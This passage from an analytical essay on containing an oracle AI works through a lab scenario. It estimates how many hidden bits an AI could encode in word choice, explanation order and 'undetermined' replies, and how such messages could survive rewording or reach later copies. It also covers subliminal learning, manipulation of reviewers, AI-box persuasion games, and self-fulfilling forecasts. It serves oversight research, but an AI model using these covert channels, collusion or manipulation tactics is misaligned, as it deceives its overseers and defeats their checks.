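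In 2002, Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography against a warden with realistic computing power is possible if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Nobody has proved that any exist, but modern encryption relies on them. If wardens could always detect hidden messages, secure encryption would be impossible too.

The proof assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret key and that the warden only reads their messages. Ordinary messages must also be unpredictable enough that no continuation ever has a probability of a half or more. Finally, the sender needs a perfect source of ordinary text and must be able to draw from it repeatedly from the same starting point. Hopper and colleagues considered this last requirement the weakest part of their constructions, because a person who writes the same letter twice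 remembers the first attempt. A language model comes much closer to meeting it, since software can rerun the model from the same point any number of times.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved two theorems about the stricter standard, in which *D* is exactly zero:

- A method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. A coupling is a joint probability distribution over hidden texts and visible texts in which each kind of text, taken alone, keeps its usual probabilities.
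- Among perfectly secure methods, the ones that carry the most information are those whose coupling has the lowest possible entropy, which means the least randomness in the pair as a whole.

They then hid random bits in the output of GPT-2, an early language model, and of models that generate speech and images. The measured *D* was no larger than the computer's rounding error. They concluded that statistical searches for hidden messages may be of little value if Cachin's assumptions hold.

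Those assumptions are demanding: the warden doesn't alter the text, and everybody knows the exact probabilities of ordinary writing. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say the second is often unrealistic because what counts as normal changes over time and depends on context. It is more realistic for an AI, because its ordinary writing is whatever it usually produces, and the software that runs it calculates a probability for every word. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) relaxes the second assumption, requiring only that each symbol depend on a limited number of the symbols immediately before it, but also shows that some assumption about the source of the text is unavoidable.

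The theorems describe an ideal sender, and the measured ability of language models to hide messages falls well short of it.

### Twenty places with two words each

A compound's number carries 5 bits. Suppose the AI also writes a 200-word explanation, and that at 20 places in it either of two words would fit, such as "large" or "big", or "shows" or "indicates". Each place doubles the number of possible versions, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, versions, and the chemists would accept any of them.

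The AI's discretion is its freedom to choose among outputs that would all be accepted, measured in bits. In addition to the 5 bits in the compound's number, the wording gives it 20 bits, enough to encode any six-digit number or name four more compounds.

A careful sender could hide less than that. The 2008 paper shows that the number of perfectly hidden bits can approach the entropy of ordinary text, which is also the most that such text can carry. If ordinary writers prefer one word of each pair 80% of the time, each place has an entropy of 0.72 bits instead of 1, so the 20 places can hide at most 14.4 bits without changing the statistics.

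Counting only pairs of words also underestimates how much an answer can hide. If the explanation gives five reasons and their order doesn't matter, there are 120 possible orders, which add 6.9 bits. Longer answers can hide more. With a free choice between two options every ten words, a 1,280-word report has room for a 128-bit encryption key.

A message is also harder to notice in the wording than in the answer itself. If the AI names compound 19 instead of compound 7 as a signal, it may have to give worse advice, and the chemists may eventually notice. Writing "big" instead of "large" doesn't make the advice any worse, so the quality of the advice wouldn't reveal the message.

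### What it costs to remove the choices

The simplest remedy is to drop the explanation, which removes all 20 bits but also takes away one of the few things the chemists could check. From an explanation, they might learn that the AI had confused two compounds or assumed equipment that the laboratory doesn't have, which they couldn't tell from "19" alone.

As a compromise, the chemists might use a fixed form that asks for the compound's number, its expected yield in one of ten bands, its hazard level on a scale of four, and the main reason from a list of eight. The form can carry at most 13.3 bits (5 + 3.3 + 2 + 3), compared with 25 for the number and the explanation together. The chemists can also test most of these answers. If the AI chooses a yield band to send a signal, it may have to give a false prediction, and the chemists will measure the yield when they make the compound.

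The form also has to fix the spacing, spelling and punctuation, or the AI could hide a message in those instead. A stricter design would accept only one exact way of writing each answer. The drawback of a form is that the chemists learn only what they thought to ask about. If compound 12 would be the best choice at a lower temperature, and the form has no box for temperature, the AI can't tell them.

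The third remedy is to have a separate system reword the explanation before anyone reads it. Wartime postal censors did something similar. According to Hopper and colleagues, they crossed out long strings of digits and often deleted harmless-looking sentences at random. In one story from the period, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The change broke a hidden code, and the recipient exposed it by wiring back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

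How well rewording removes a hidden message depends on how much it changes. Hopper and colleagues note that a warden who may replace each message with a fresh ordinary one destroys any hidden information. But they also prove that a sender who builds in enough redundancy can get a message past a warden who may make only limited changes. In the laboratory, a rewriter that makes its own choice at all 20 places removes the 20 bits. But a rewriter that has to preserve the meaning can't remove choices that affect it. If there are eight good reasons for making compound 19 and the AI mentions three, it can pick them in 56 ways, so its choice can carry 5.8 bits through the rewording.

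Rewording also introduces errors. "May react with water" can turn into "reacts with water", and chemists who see only the second version don't know that the AI was unsure. They also have to trust the rewriter, which has the same freedom over the wording that the AI had, so they gain very little if the rewriter is another copy of the AI.

None of these measures reduces the total hidden information to zero, and by Schroeder de Witt's argument about strategic senders, even one bit may be enough to do harm.

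### Who could read the message?

The theorems on undetectable messages assume that the sender and receiver agreed on a key beforehand, which is an obstacle for an AI that has never been in contact with anyone outside. It would be less of an obstacle if an accomplice had planted the key by tampering with the AI's training.

A hidden message may not always require a secret key. Schroeder de Witt argues that reasoning systems can rely on shared knowledge instead of a prior agreement, and that undetectable channels can work without a secret key if the text is unpredictable enough. His argument is theoretical, and he reports no experiment in which AI systems did this.

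Overseers could look for such a channel by posing as the accomplice and seeing whether the AI responds. Schroeder de Witt expects this to fail once AI systems can authenticate their messages, because overseers won't be able to prove that they are the accomplice.

Another copy of the AI is more likely than a stranger to understand a hidden message, because it has had the same training and can consider which code it would have chosen. This matters because using one copy of a model to check another is a convenient form of oversight. If the laboratory has a second copy review the first one's explanations, it gives them to the reader most likely to understand a hidden message and relies on that reader to report it.

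The AI could also send hidden messages to its later self, even if the chemists reset the hardware after every question. Suppose they keep its explanations in a laboratory notebook and include them with each month's question to show the AI what it has already recommended. Anything hidden in the wording would be included too, and after a year the notebook could hold 240 hidden bits. The chemists can prevent this by recording only the compound numbers and the results, but then the AI can't build on its earlier reasoning.

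### Models trained on another model's answers

The last possible receiver is a model that developers train on the AI's answers. Developers commonly build smaller or cheaper models by training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher." In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning, and it requires no secret code and no intention to send anything.

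van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They gave a teacher model an instruction that it loved a particular animal, and then asked it only to continue lists of numbers. Each teacher wrote 30,000 continuations of up to ten numbers between 0 and 999. A filter discarded anything that wasn't a properly formatted list, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.

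They trained a student on those lists, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the instruction. They trained a second student, the control, on lists from a model that had never received the instruction. Then they asked both students to name their favourite animal.

The results confirmed the original finding, but unevenly. With Qwen, a Chinese model, students named their teacher's favourite animal more often than the control did when it was an eagle, panda or phoenix, but less often when it was an elephant, dog or tiger. The effect was stronger for politicians. The control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher set up to favour him did so in about 78%. The effect was smaller in Gemma, a Google model, than in Qwen, and almost absent in the French model Ministral.

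The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists by a teacher with the trait from lists by one without it. It scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A developer who screened the lists for anything suspicious would probably have found nothing to remove.

The effect became stronger when the researchers repeated the test with two-digit and one-digit numbers. They had expected it to weaken because the teacher had less room to express a preference. They suggest that a smaller set of numbers may concentrate the signal. Shorter answers therefore don't automatically protect a student, although the total amount of data was still large. A list of ten one-digit numbers can carry up to 33 bits, so 10,000 lists can carry about 330,000. At one answer a month, the laboratory's AI would need more than 800 years to produce 10,000 answers, but a popular chatbot could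 produce that many very quickly.

The effect usually depends on the teacher and student having the same origin. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes it as most consistent when both derive from the same model. According to *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, training Qwen on numbers from a GPT model does not pass on the trait. The post also reports that traits did pass between different models when the teacher answered open-ended questions instead.

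In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced the effect to the few points in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens (words, numbers or pieces of them). These points made up roughly 5 to 18% of the tokens, and most of the effect disappeared when the researchers left them out of the training. Paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers was also usually enough to disrupt the effect.

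*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. LoRA is a low-compute training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. Nief and colleagues varied the size of the add-on. In Qwen, the share of answers that named a wolf rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% at the most effective size, but the effect weakened when the add-on was much smaller or larger. It disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, a Meta model.

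The prompt mattered just as much. The 50.4% came from a student that saw Qwen's standard opening instruction in both training and testing. When the researchers removed that instruction for the test, the figure never rose above 13.1%. When they instead told the student in both training and testing that it was ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%. They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable channel.

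The replication by van der Weijden and colleagues doesn't settle this dispute, because it also used LoRA. Nief and colleagues can't say whether their explanation covers the original experiments on OpenAI's models, where the effect was strong and consistent, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The safest reading is that the effect occurs under some common training conditions but not others, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

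Other experiments have found the effect in places where a developer might not look. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had a judge model score a student's own outputs and trained the student on the scores. The student picked up the judge's hidden trait without seeing anything the judge had written. They detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a teacher's preference for a particular letter in multiple-choice questions passed to the student in seven of eight models, though the shift ranged from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. A similar bias in the laboratory's AI could lead it to favour a compound because of its place in the list.

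The most worrying case for a confined AI is an ordinary one in which a developer builds the next version from the same base model and trains it partly on the current version's answers. Subliminal learning works best when the two models share a base model. Cloud and colleagues used it to transfer misaligned behaviour as well as a fondness for animals. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracks traits through a chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Traits that reached the first student faded only slowly in the later ones.

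Testing the new model for the old model's known faults may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that when a teacher model has one preference, a different, unintended preference sometimes grows more in its student than the original does. Keeping the confined AI's answers out of the next model's training data is a more dependable protection, but developers then lose an easy source of examples from a system they presumably built because it knew more than they did.

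## Can an answer manipulate the person who reads it?

If the AI has a purpose of its own, it can pick whichever answer will lead the chemists to serve that purpose. A message hidden in the wording would achieve nothing unless somebody could decode it, but the chemists read the answer itself and intend to act on it. Shielding the machine or rewording its explanation won't prevent this, because the plain meaning of the answer is what influences them.

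An AI manipulates its readers when it chooses an answer to influence what they do next, rather than because it best answers their question. It can do this by giving a false answer, leaving something out of a true one, appealing to the readers' feelings or conscience, or withholding an answer.

### How the AI could get compound 19 made

Suppose compound 7 is the best candidate, but the AI has some reason to want compound 19 made. The simplest method is to lie and name 19. To catch such lies, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to *Thinking inside the box*, suggests that the chemists ask only questions they could solve themselves given enough time, and then work out the answers to a random selection. They have to choose which questions to check after the AI has replied, because an AI that can tell which questions are tests may answer those differently.

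If 3 in every 1,000 answers were wrong, 1,000 random checks would find no errors only about 5% of the time, so finding none is good evidence that the AI is usually right. But the checks could easily miss a single decisive lie. If the AI lies once in 10,000 answers and the chemists check 1,000 of them, they have a 10% chance of checking the lie. The question about the 32 compounds also fails the first condition, since the chemists asked it because they couldn't rank the compounds themselves.

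The AI could also mislead the chemists without lying. Suppose compounds 7 and 19 are equally promising, so naming 19 is defensible, but 19 gives off a poisonous gas during synthesis. The AI could name 19, explain that it is cheap, stable and quick to make, and leave out the gas. A reviewer who checked every sentence would find no mistakes. The chemists would notice the omission only if they thought of the gas on their own.

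An answer can also manipulate its reader by appealing to feeling or conscience. The AI might write that compound 19 could lead to a drug for a fatal childhood disease, and that every month of delay means more deaths. Whether or not this is true, it makes careful checking feel wrong. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that altruism does not protect operators from manipulation, because a capable oracle could offer them a world without poverty, war or disease. The oracle could also play on rivalries between operators, or be so useful that, after some years, nobody dares to turn it off.

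The subtlest method, described by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom in *Thinking inside the box*, is to answer "undetermined" to chosen questions. An oracle that may only reply "yes", "no" or "undetermined" can still steer research this way. Suppose the chemists ask whether each of 32 compounds is worth making, and the AI has worked out that only compounds 3, 7, 12 and 19 are. It truthfully answers "no" for the other 28, but it says "yes" to compound 19 and "undetermined" to 3, 7 and 12, so the chemists make compound 19.

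Every "yes" and "no" on that list would pass any check. The chemists can't prove that the three "undetermined" replies were false either, because they would have to know what the AI had been able to work out. For each of the 32 compounds, the AI can choose between the truth and "undetermined", so it has 2³² possible sets of replies without a false "yes" or "no". That gives it 32 bits of discretion, compared with the 5 bits it takes to name a compound.

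The chemists could forbid the answer "undetermined", but then the AI would have to guess when it didn't know, and they would mistake its guesses for knowledge. A better defence is to record which questions the AI declines and look for a pattern. If the AI keeps declining questions about one family of compounds, and chemists elsewhere find those questions easy, somebody should ask why. Finding such a pattern could take years, and by then the laboratory may have given up on those compounds.

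### The AI-box games

Lies, omissions and withheld answers work on readers who trust the AI. Changing the mind of someone determined to resist is much harder, and the best-known attempts to show it is possible are a series of games.

In the early 2000s, people often suggested to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, that developers could keep an AI in sealed hardware and talk to it through a single text channel. He replied that the AI would persuade the developers to let it out. When people said that nothing could persuade them to release an AI, he offered to play the AI.

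In the game, two people talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. One plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking. If the gatekeeper doesn't release the AI, the AI player pays a small sum. Neither may reveal what they said unless both agree.

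Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. He won both games, as he recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* People then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games at these higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

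Other people have had mixed results. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, by the forum user Tuxedage, reports one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, in which he talked the AI player into conceding. He later gave his record as three wins and three losses. That appears to include his win as gatekeeper, so he would have won two of his five games as the AI. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015), by another user, pinkgothic, also reports a win as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, by Datawitch, describes giving in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes losing to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

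In these accounts, AI players won 7 of 14 games. People are more likely to write about a surprising result, so the share of all gatekeepers who would give in may be lower. At least two people who commented on Datawitch's post said they had won as gatekeepers, one of them "with ease", and one commenter wondered how many such wins go unreported.

The secrecy makes the results even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky wanted the arguments kept secret so that nobody could read the winning one and claim they would have resisted it. But the secrecy also hides why the gatekeepers gave in. A gatekeeper might have heard an argument that a real AI could use, or might have decided that a win for the AI would make people take the danger more seriously. People who read the logs of two of Tuxedage's games confirmed that the players had followed the rules, but Tuxedage didn't publish the logs.

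The gatekeepers were also volunteers, and unusual ones. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who favoured boxing and couldn't imagine being persuaded. Many later players came from LessWrong, where long abstract arguments are popular. One commenter there suggested that its members might lose because, unlike most people, they take arguments too seriously. Every gatekeeper also knew that giving in would not release a real AI.

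Some differences between the game and a real container favour the gatekeeper. A commenter on the "frustrating" game pointed out that a real gatekeeper could think about the AI's argument overnight and ask other people about it, which the game's rules forbid. Other differences favour the AI, which might be much more persuasive than any human player and could have months instead of hours to make its case.

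Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they count against the belief that a firm decision is enough to protect anyone. A gatekeeper called Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning. Alexei held out but came close to giving in a couple of times, and he concluded that his failure to think of an argument that would persuade him was little evidence that none existed. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage, later decided that this had been the wrong choice, but a real AI would already have been out by then.

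The AI's task is also harder in the games than in the laboratory, because it wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases it. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint for a dangerous machine has not lost. The laboratory's AI can affect the outside world without being released if the chemists are willing to make compound 19.

### What controlled experiments found

*Artificial Influence* (2023) gave several general reasons to expect AI to become more persuasive than people. An AI can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, it doesn't tire, and it has no reputation to protect. Researchers have since tested AI persuasion on a large scale, with control groups and published methods.

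*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports a study of 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models that the researchers had told which way to persuade them, then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. In the average condition, the conversations moved ratings 9.4 points further in the intended direction than in a control group that had no such conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

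Some participants read a 200-word message written by an AI instead of talking to one. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with the larger GPT-4.5, so the message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. If the chemists accepted a single written answer from the AI and asked no follow-up questions, they would probably reduce its persuasive power, but most of it could remain.

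The researchers also tried eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts and evidence was more effective than any other strategy, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated as more true than false, but the most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

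One test suggests that lying didn't help persuade people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive than when they asked it for facts. Falsehoods may be mostly a by-product of producing so many claims. Checking facts therefore won't necessarily protect the laboratory's chemists, since an AI could push them towards compound 19 with a large number of true claims.

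The experiment also supports a prediction in *Artificial Influence*. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. They covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table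 shows how many points on a 100-point scale each group moved people's opinions on UK policies, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

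Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching and practised for about eight hours against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

The AI's lead depended on speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This gives some support for keeping answers short, but the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion.

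In the last experiment, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. After talking to the AI, they gave 21.3 pence more on average than people who had talked about something neutral. After talking to fundraisers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity, they gave 6.6 pence more.

The effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, about ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. The effect on donations had also become too small to detect after about four and a half months.

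### Would the chemists be any harder to persuade?

These results leave room for doubt. A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale leaves most people near where they started, and the AI's effect had mostly disappeared within a year. The experiments mainly measured opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. The donation came out of a small bonus that participants had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated. Finally, the participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and few people would otherwise spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a chatbot about policy.

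The evidence on personalisation also gives the sceptic some support. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* supposes that an oracle could guess each person's weaknesses and find the argument that would work on them. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the participants, in some cases including age, political views and reasons for holding an opinion. This made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. The models of the time persuaded people much more through good general arguments than through knowledge of their audience. However, they had only a few survey answers to work with, and an oracle might learn far more from months of conversation with the same four or five chemists.

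These objections are strong against the fear that AI could easily persuade a whole population, but weaker against fears about an oracle, which may need to influence only one reader, once. An effect that fades in ten months lasts long enough if the chemists start the synthesis tomorrow. They will also finish reading the answer, because that is part of their job. Unlike the participants in the experiments, who already had views on the policies, the chemists have no ranking of their own to defend, so the AI may only have to persuade them that it is competent.

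Average shifts in opinion also don't show how many people changed sides. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of those who had opposed a policy before talking to the AI supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. Many people hold weak views on ordinary policy questions like these, so a request to open the container would be unlikely to succeed as often. But an AI that can choose whom to persuade and when doesn't need such a high success rate.

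Repeated attempts are less likely to succeed if someone notices the failures. Suppose each manipulative answer has a 1% chance of working. If the AI could try 100 times without consequences, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But suppose the chemists notice one failed attempt in ten and shut the AI down when they do. The chance that it ever succeeds then falls to about 9%, however many questions they ask. Good detection can therefore help protect a reader who is sometimes open to manipulation, but it does little against an AI that waits for one promising opportunity.

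There is less evidence on readers who have been warned. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but a label is a much weaker warning than being told the writer may be trying to deceive you. Their own participants were poor at spotting false claims. Whether people felt that the persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

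There is also little evidence on experts. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0, but neither set of experiments tested professionals on questions from their own field. A chemist may be far better at spotting a wrong claim about a reaction than a member of the public is at spotting one about housing policy. However, the chemist has this advantage only on questions they know about, and people have most reason to consult an oracle on questions beyond their own knowledge.

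### Asking several experts to review the answer

The AI-box games leave out the most obvious precaution, making the AI convince more than one person. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers but left it to others to try. The laboratory could require three experts to approve every answer before anyone acts on it.

The benefit of having three experts check an answer depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each expert would miss a bad answer 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But suppose one bad answer in ten has a flaw that nobody in the field could spot. Each expert still misses 30% overall, but all three miss about 11%, and adding more experts cannot bring that figure below 10%. A capable AI that wanted to deceive the experts would look for answers with such flaws.

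The experts will also make the same mistakes if they all read the same persuasive explanation, or if the most senior one speaks first. The laboratory can reduce this by having each expert write down an opinion of the 32 compounds before seeing the AI's answer, and by keeping the experts apart until they have voted. It could also show one expert only the compound's number, so that the AI's arguments can't influence that person, but then that expert can't spot a mistake in the AI's reasoning.

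Requiring all three experts to agree means that more good answers will be rejected. If each expert independently rejects 10% of good answers, only 73% will get past all three. Some of the rejected answers will be the surprising ones that the laboratory wanted an oracle for. A majority vote would reject fewer good answers, but the AI would then have to persuade only two experts.

Experts can't say whether compound 19 is the best of the 32, but they may well be able to answer an easier question, whether it is safe to make. A chemist who works through the synthesis step by step, without the AI's explanation, has a fair chance of noticing that it produces a poisonous gas. This review protects against dangers that people already understand. It doesn't stop the AI from steering the laboratory towards a harmless compound for reasons of its own, and it can't recover the three good compounds that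 the AI marked "undetermined", because the experts never receive an answer to review for those.

Other AIs could help with those. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate with each other. A lie would work only if they all told the same one. If two oracles each named one of the 31 wrong compounds at random, they would agree only once in 31 times. If one oracle marked compound 7 "undetermined" and another said "yes", the chemists would know to check that compound.

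Real oracles would not choose their lies at random, though, and two that both wanted compound 19 made would agree every time. The paper therefore recommends using very different oracles, ideally ones that have different motives and don't know each other's. Two copies of the same model would meet neither condition. Even oracles from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so the chemists should treat their agreement as weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked out the answer separately.

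## Can a prediction bring about what it predicts?

An AI can influence people without lying to them, hiding anything or playing on their feelings. Suppose the chemists ask it how likely they are to make compound 19 this month. If it says 90%, they order plenty of reagents, all work on the synthesis, and try again if the first batch fails. If it says 10%, one of them tries once and gives up. Either forecast could turn out to be accurate, because the chemists' effort depends on what they hear.

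A self-fulfilling prediction comes true partly because somebody announced it. A prediction can also defeat itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it until it is no longer clear. Performativity is the general name for a prediction's effect on what it predicts.

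### Election forecasts and turnout

Researchers have measured this effect in elections, where a voter who thinks the result is settled has less reason to vote. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) gave 1,171 people $15 each and had them play five rounds of a simulated election game. In each round, participants joined one of two teams at random, saw a forecast of their team's chance of winning, and decided whether to pay $1 to vote. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

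A forecast 20 percentage points away from even odds lowered voting by 3.4% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 5.1%). A forecast 40 points away lowered it by 6.9% (3.6% to 10.2%). Participants also saw each team's projected share of the vote, which had no detectable effect on whether they voted.

In a separate survey of 4,151 people, the researchers described the same lead in two ways. People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5%, while those who read that she had an 87% chance of winning expected her to get 64.6% of the vote. So an AI that could only make true statements could still influence its readers by choosing how to describe the same evidence.

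Not everyone accepts the finding on turnout. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in a blog post, *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). The forecaster Nate Silver had said none of the evidence supported the claim. Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar studies, had found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people. In the survey by Westwood and colleagues, about 93% of people also said they would vote, whatever forecast they saw, but saying so takes much less effort than voting. Gelman rejected Silver's criticism but didn't know whether forecasts could swing a real election.

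Evidence from real elections also suggests that predicting a result can affect the vote. Until 2005, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls had revealed the result in mainland France. A reform then moved their vote to the day before. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compared turnout before and after the reform and estimated that knowing the exit polls had reduced it by about 11 percentage points. Knowing them had also made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* found a smaller drop in turnout, of 3 to 4 points, after foreign media published exit polls early. These effects may be larger than those of an ordinary forecast because an exit poll leaves much less doubt about who will win.

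Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change the winner. In the game, the forecasts reduced turnout about equally on the leading and trailing sides. A forecast helps bring about its own result only if it affects the two sides differently, as it does when people switch to the expected winner.

### When an announced forecast still comes true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so change the economy it described.

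To test this argument, let *p* be the announced probability of an event, and let the reaction function *f*(*p*) be the probability of the event once people have heard *p* and acted on it. A forecast is self-consistent if *p* = *f*(*p*), meaning it is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. If the chemists have a 90% chance of success after hearing "90%", the forecast is self-consistent.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and a paper by Herbert Simon from the same year replied to Morgenstern. They proved that a self-consistent forecast always exists if *f* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

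Simon's argument can be shown on a square with the announced probability *p* along the bottom, the resulting probability *f*(*p*) up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The graph of *f* starts on the left edge, where *p* is 0, so it starts on or above the diagonal. It ends on the right edge, where *p* is 1, so it ends on or below the diagonal. If the graph has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal at least once, and each point where it does is a self-consistent forecast.

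The proof fails if a small change in the prediction can abruptly change what people do. Suppose the synthesis of compound 19 releases poisonous gas into the room 30% of the time, or 1% of the time if the chemists install an extractor first. They install it only if the AI puts the risk at 10% or more. The true risk is then 30% if the AI announces a figure below 10% and 1% if it announces 10% or more, so no figure it announces can be correct.

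Economists have also found limits to the result. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) still held in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions tend to defeat themselves.

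The 1954 proofs did not show how to find a self-consistent forecast when nobody knows the reaction function. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a method that learns from past announcements and outcomes. It works even when a small change in the forecast causes a large change in how people react, because the forecaster can choose its announcement partly at random. In the gas example, the AI could announce 9.9% on 31% of occasions and 10% on the rest. Gas would then escape about 10% of the time overall, as forecast. But the forecasts would be accurate only on average, and chemists who heard "9.9%" would face a 30% risk.

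### A company whose profit depends on its forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe an oracle that forecasts company profits to an audience of investors and customers. A company's actual profit is 70% of what it would have earned without a forecast, plus 60% of the profit the oracle announces. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast therefore earns

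0.7 × 6 + 0.6*p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*,

where *p* is the announced profit.

If the oracle announces 6, the company earns 7.8. The forecast would have been right if nobody had heard it, and that is when a counterfactual oracle earns its reward. If the oracle instead announces 7.8, the company earns 8.88, and if it announces 8.88, the company earns about 9.53. Each forecast is still too low, but by less than the one before.

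The process stops when the announced and actual profits are the same number, *p*. If *p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*, then 0.4*p* = 4.2, so *p* = 10.5 is the only self-consistent forecast. An oracle that makes this forecast will have a perfect record, and the company will earn 75% more than if the oracle had said nothing.

Developers often do something similar when they update a model. They release it, then retrain it on new data collected after people have reacted to the old version. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the idea of self-consistency to this situation. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own release produces, so that retraining wouldn't change it.

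They also proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough compared with how sharply the training penalises errors. For the company, with squared error as the penalty, an extra unit of announced profit must add less than one unit of actual profit. Here an extra unit adds 0.6, so each new announcement shrinks the gap between the oracle's forecast and the stable value of 10.5 to 60% of what it was. The gap starts at 4.5 and is less than 0.03 after ten revisions.

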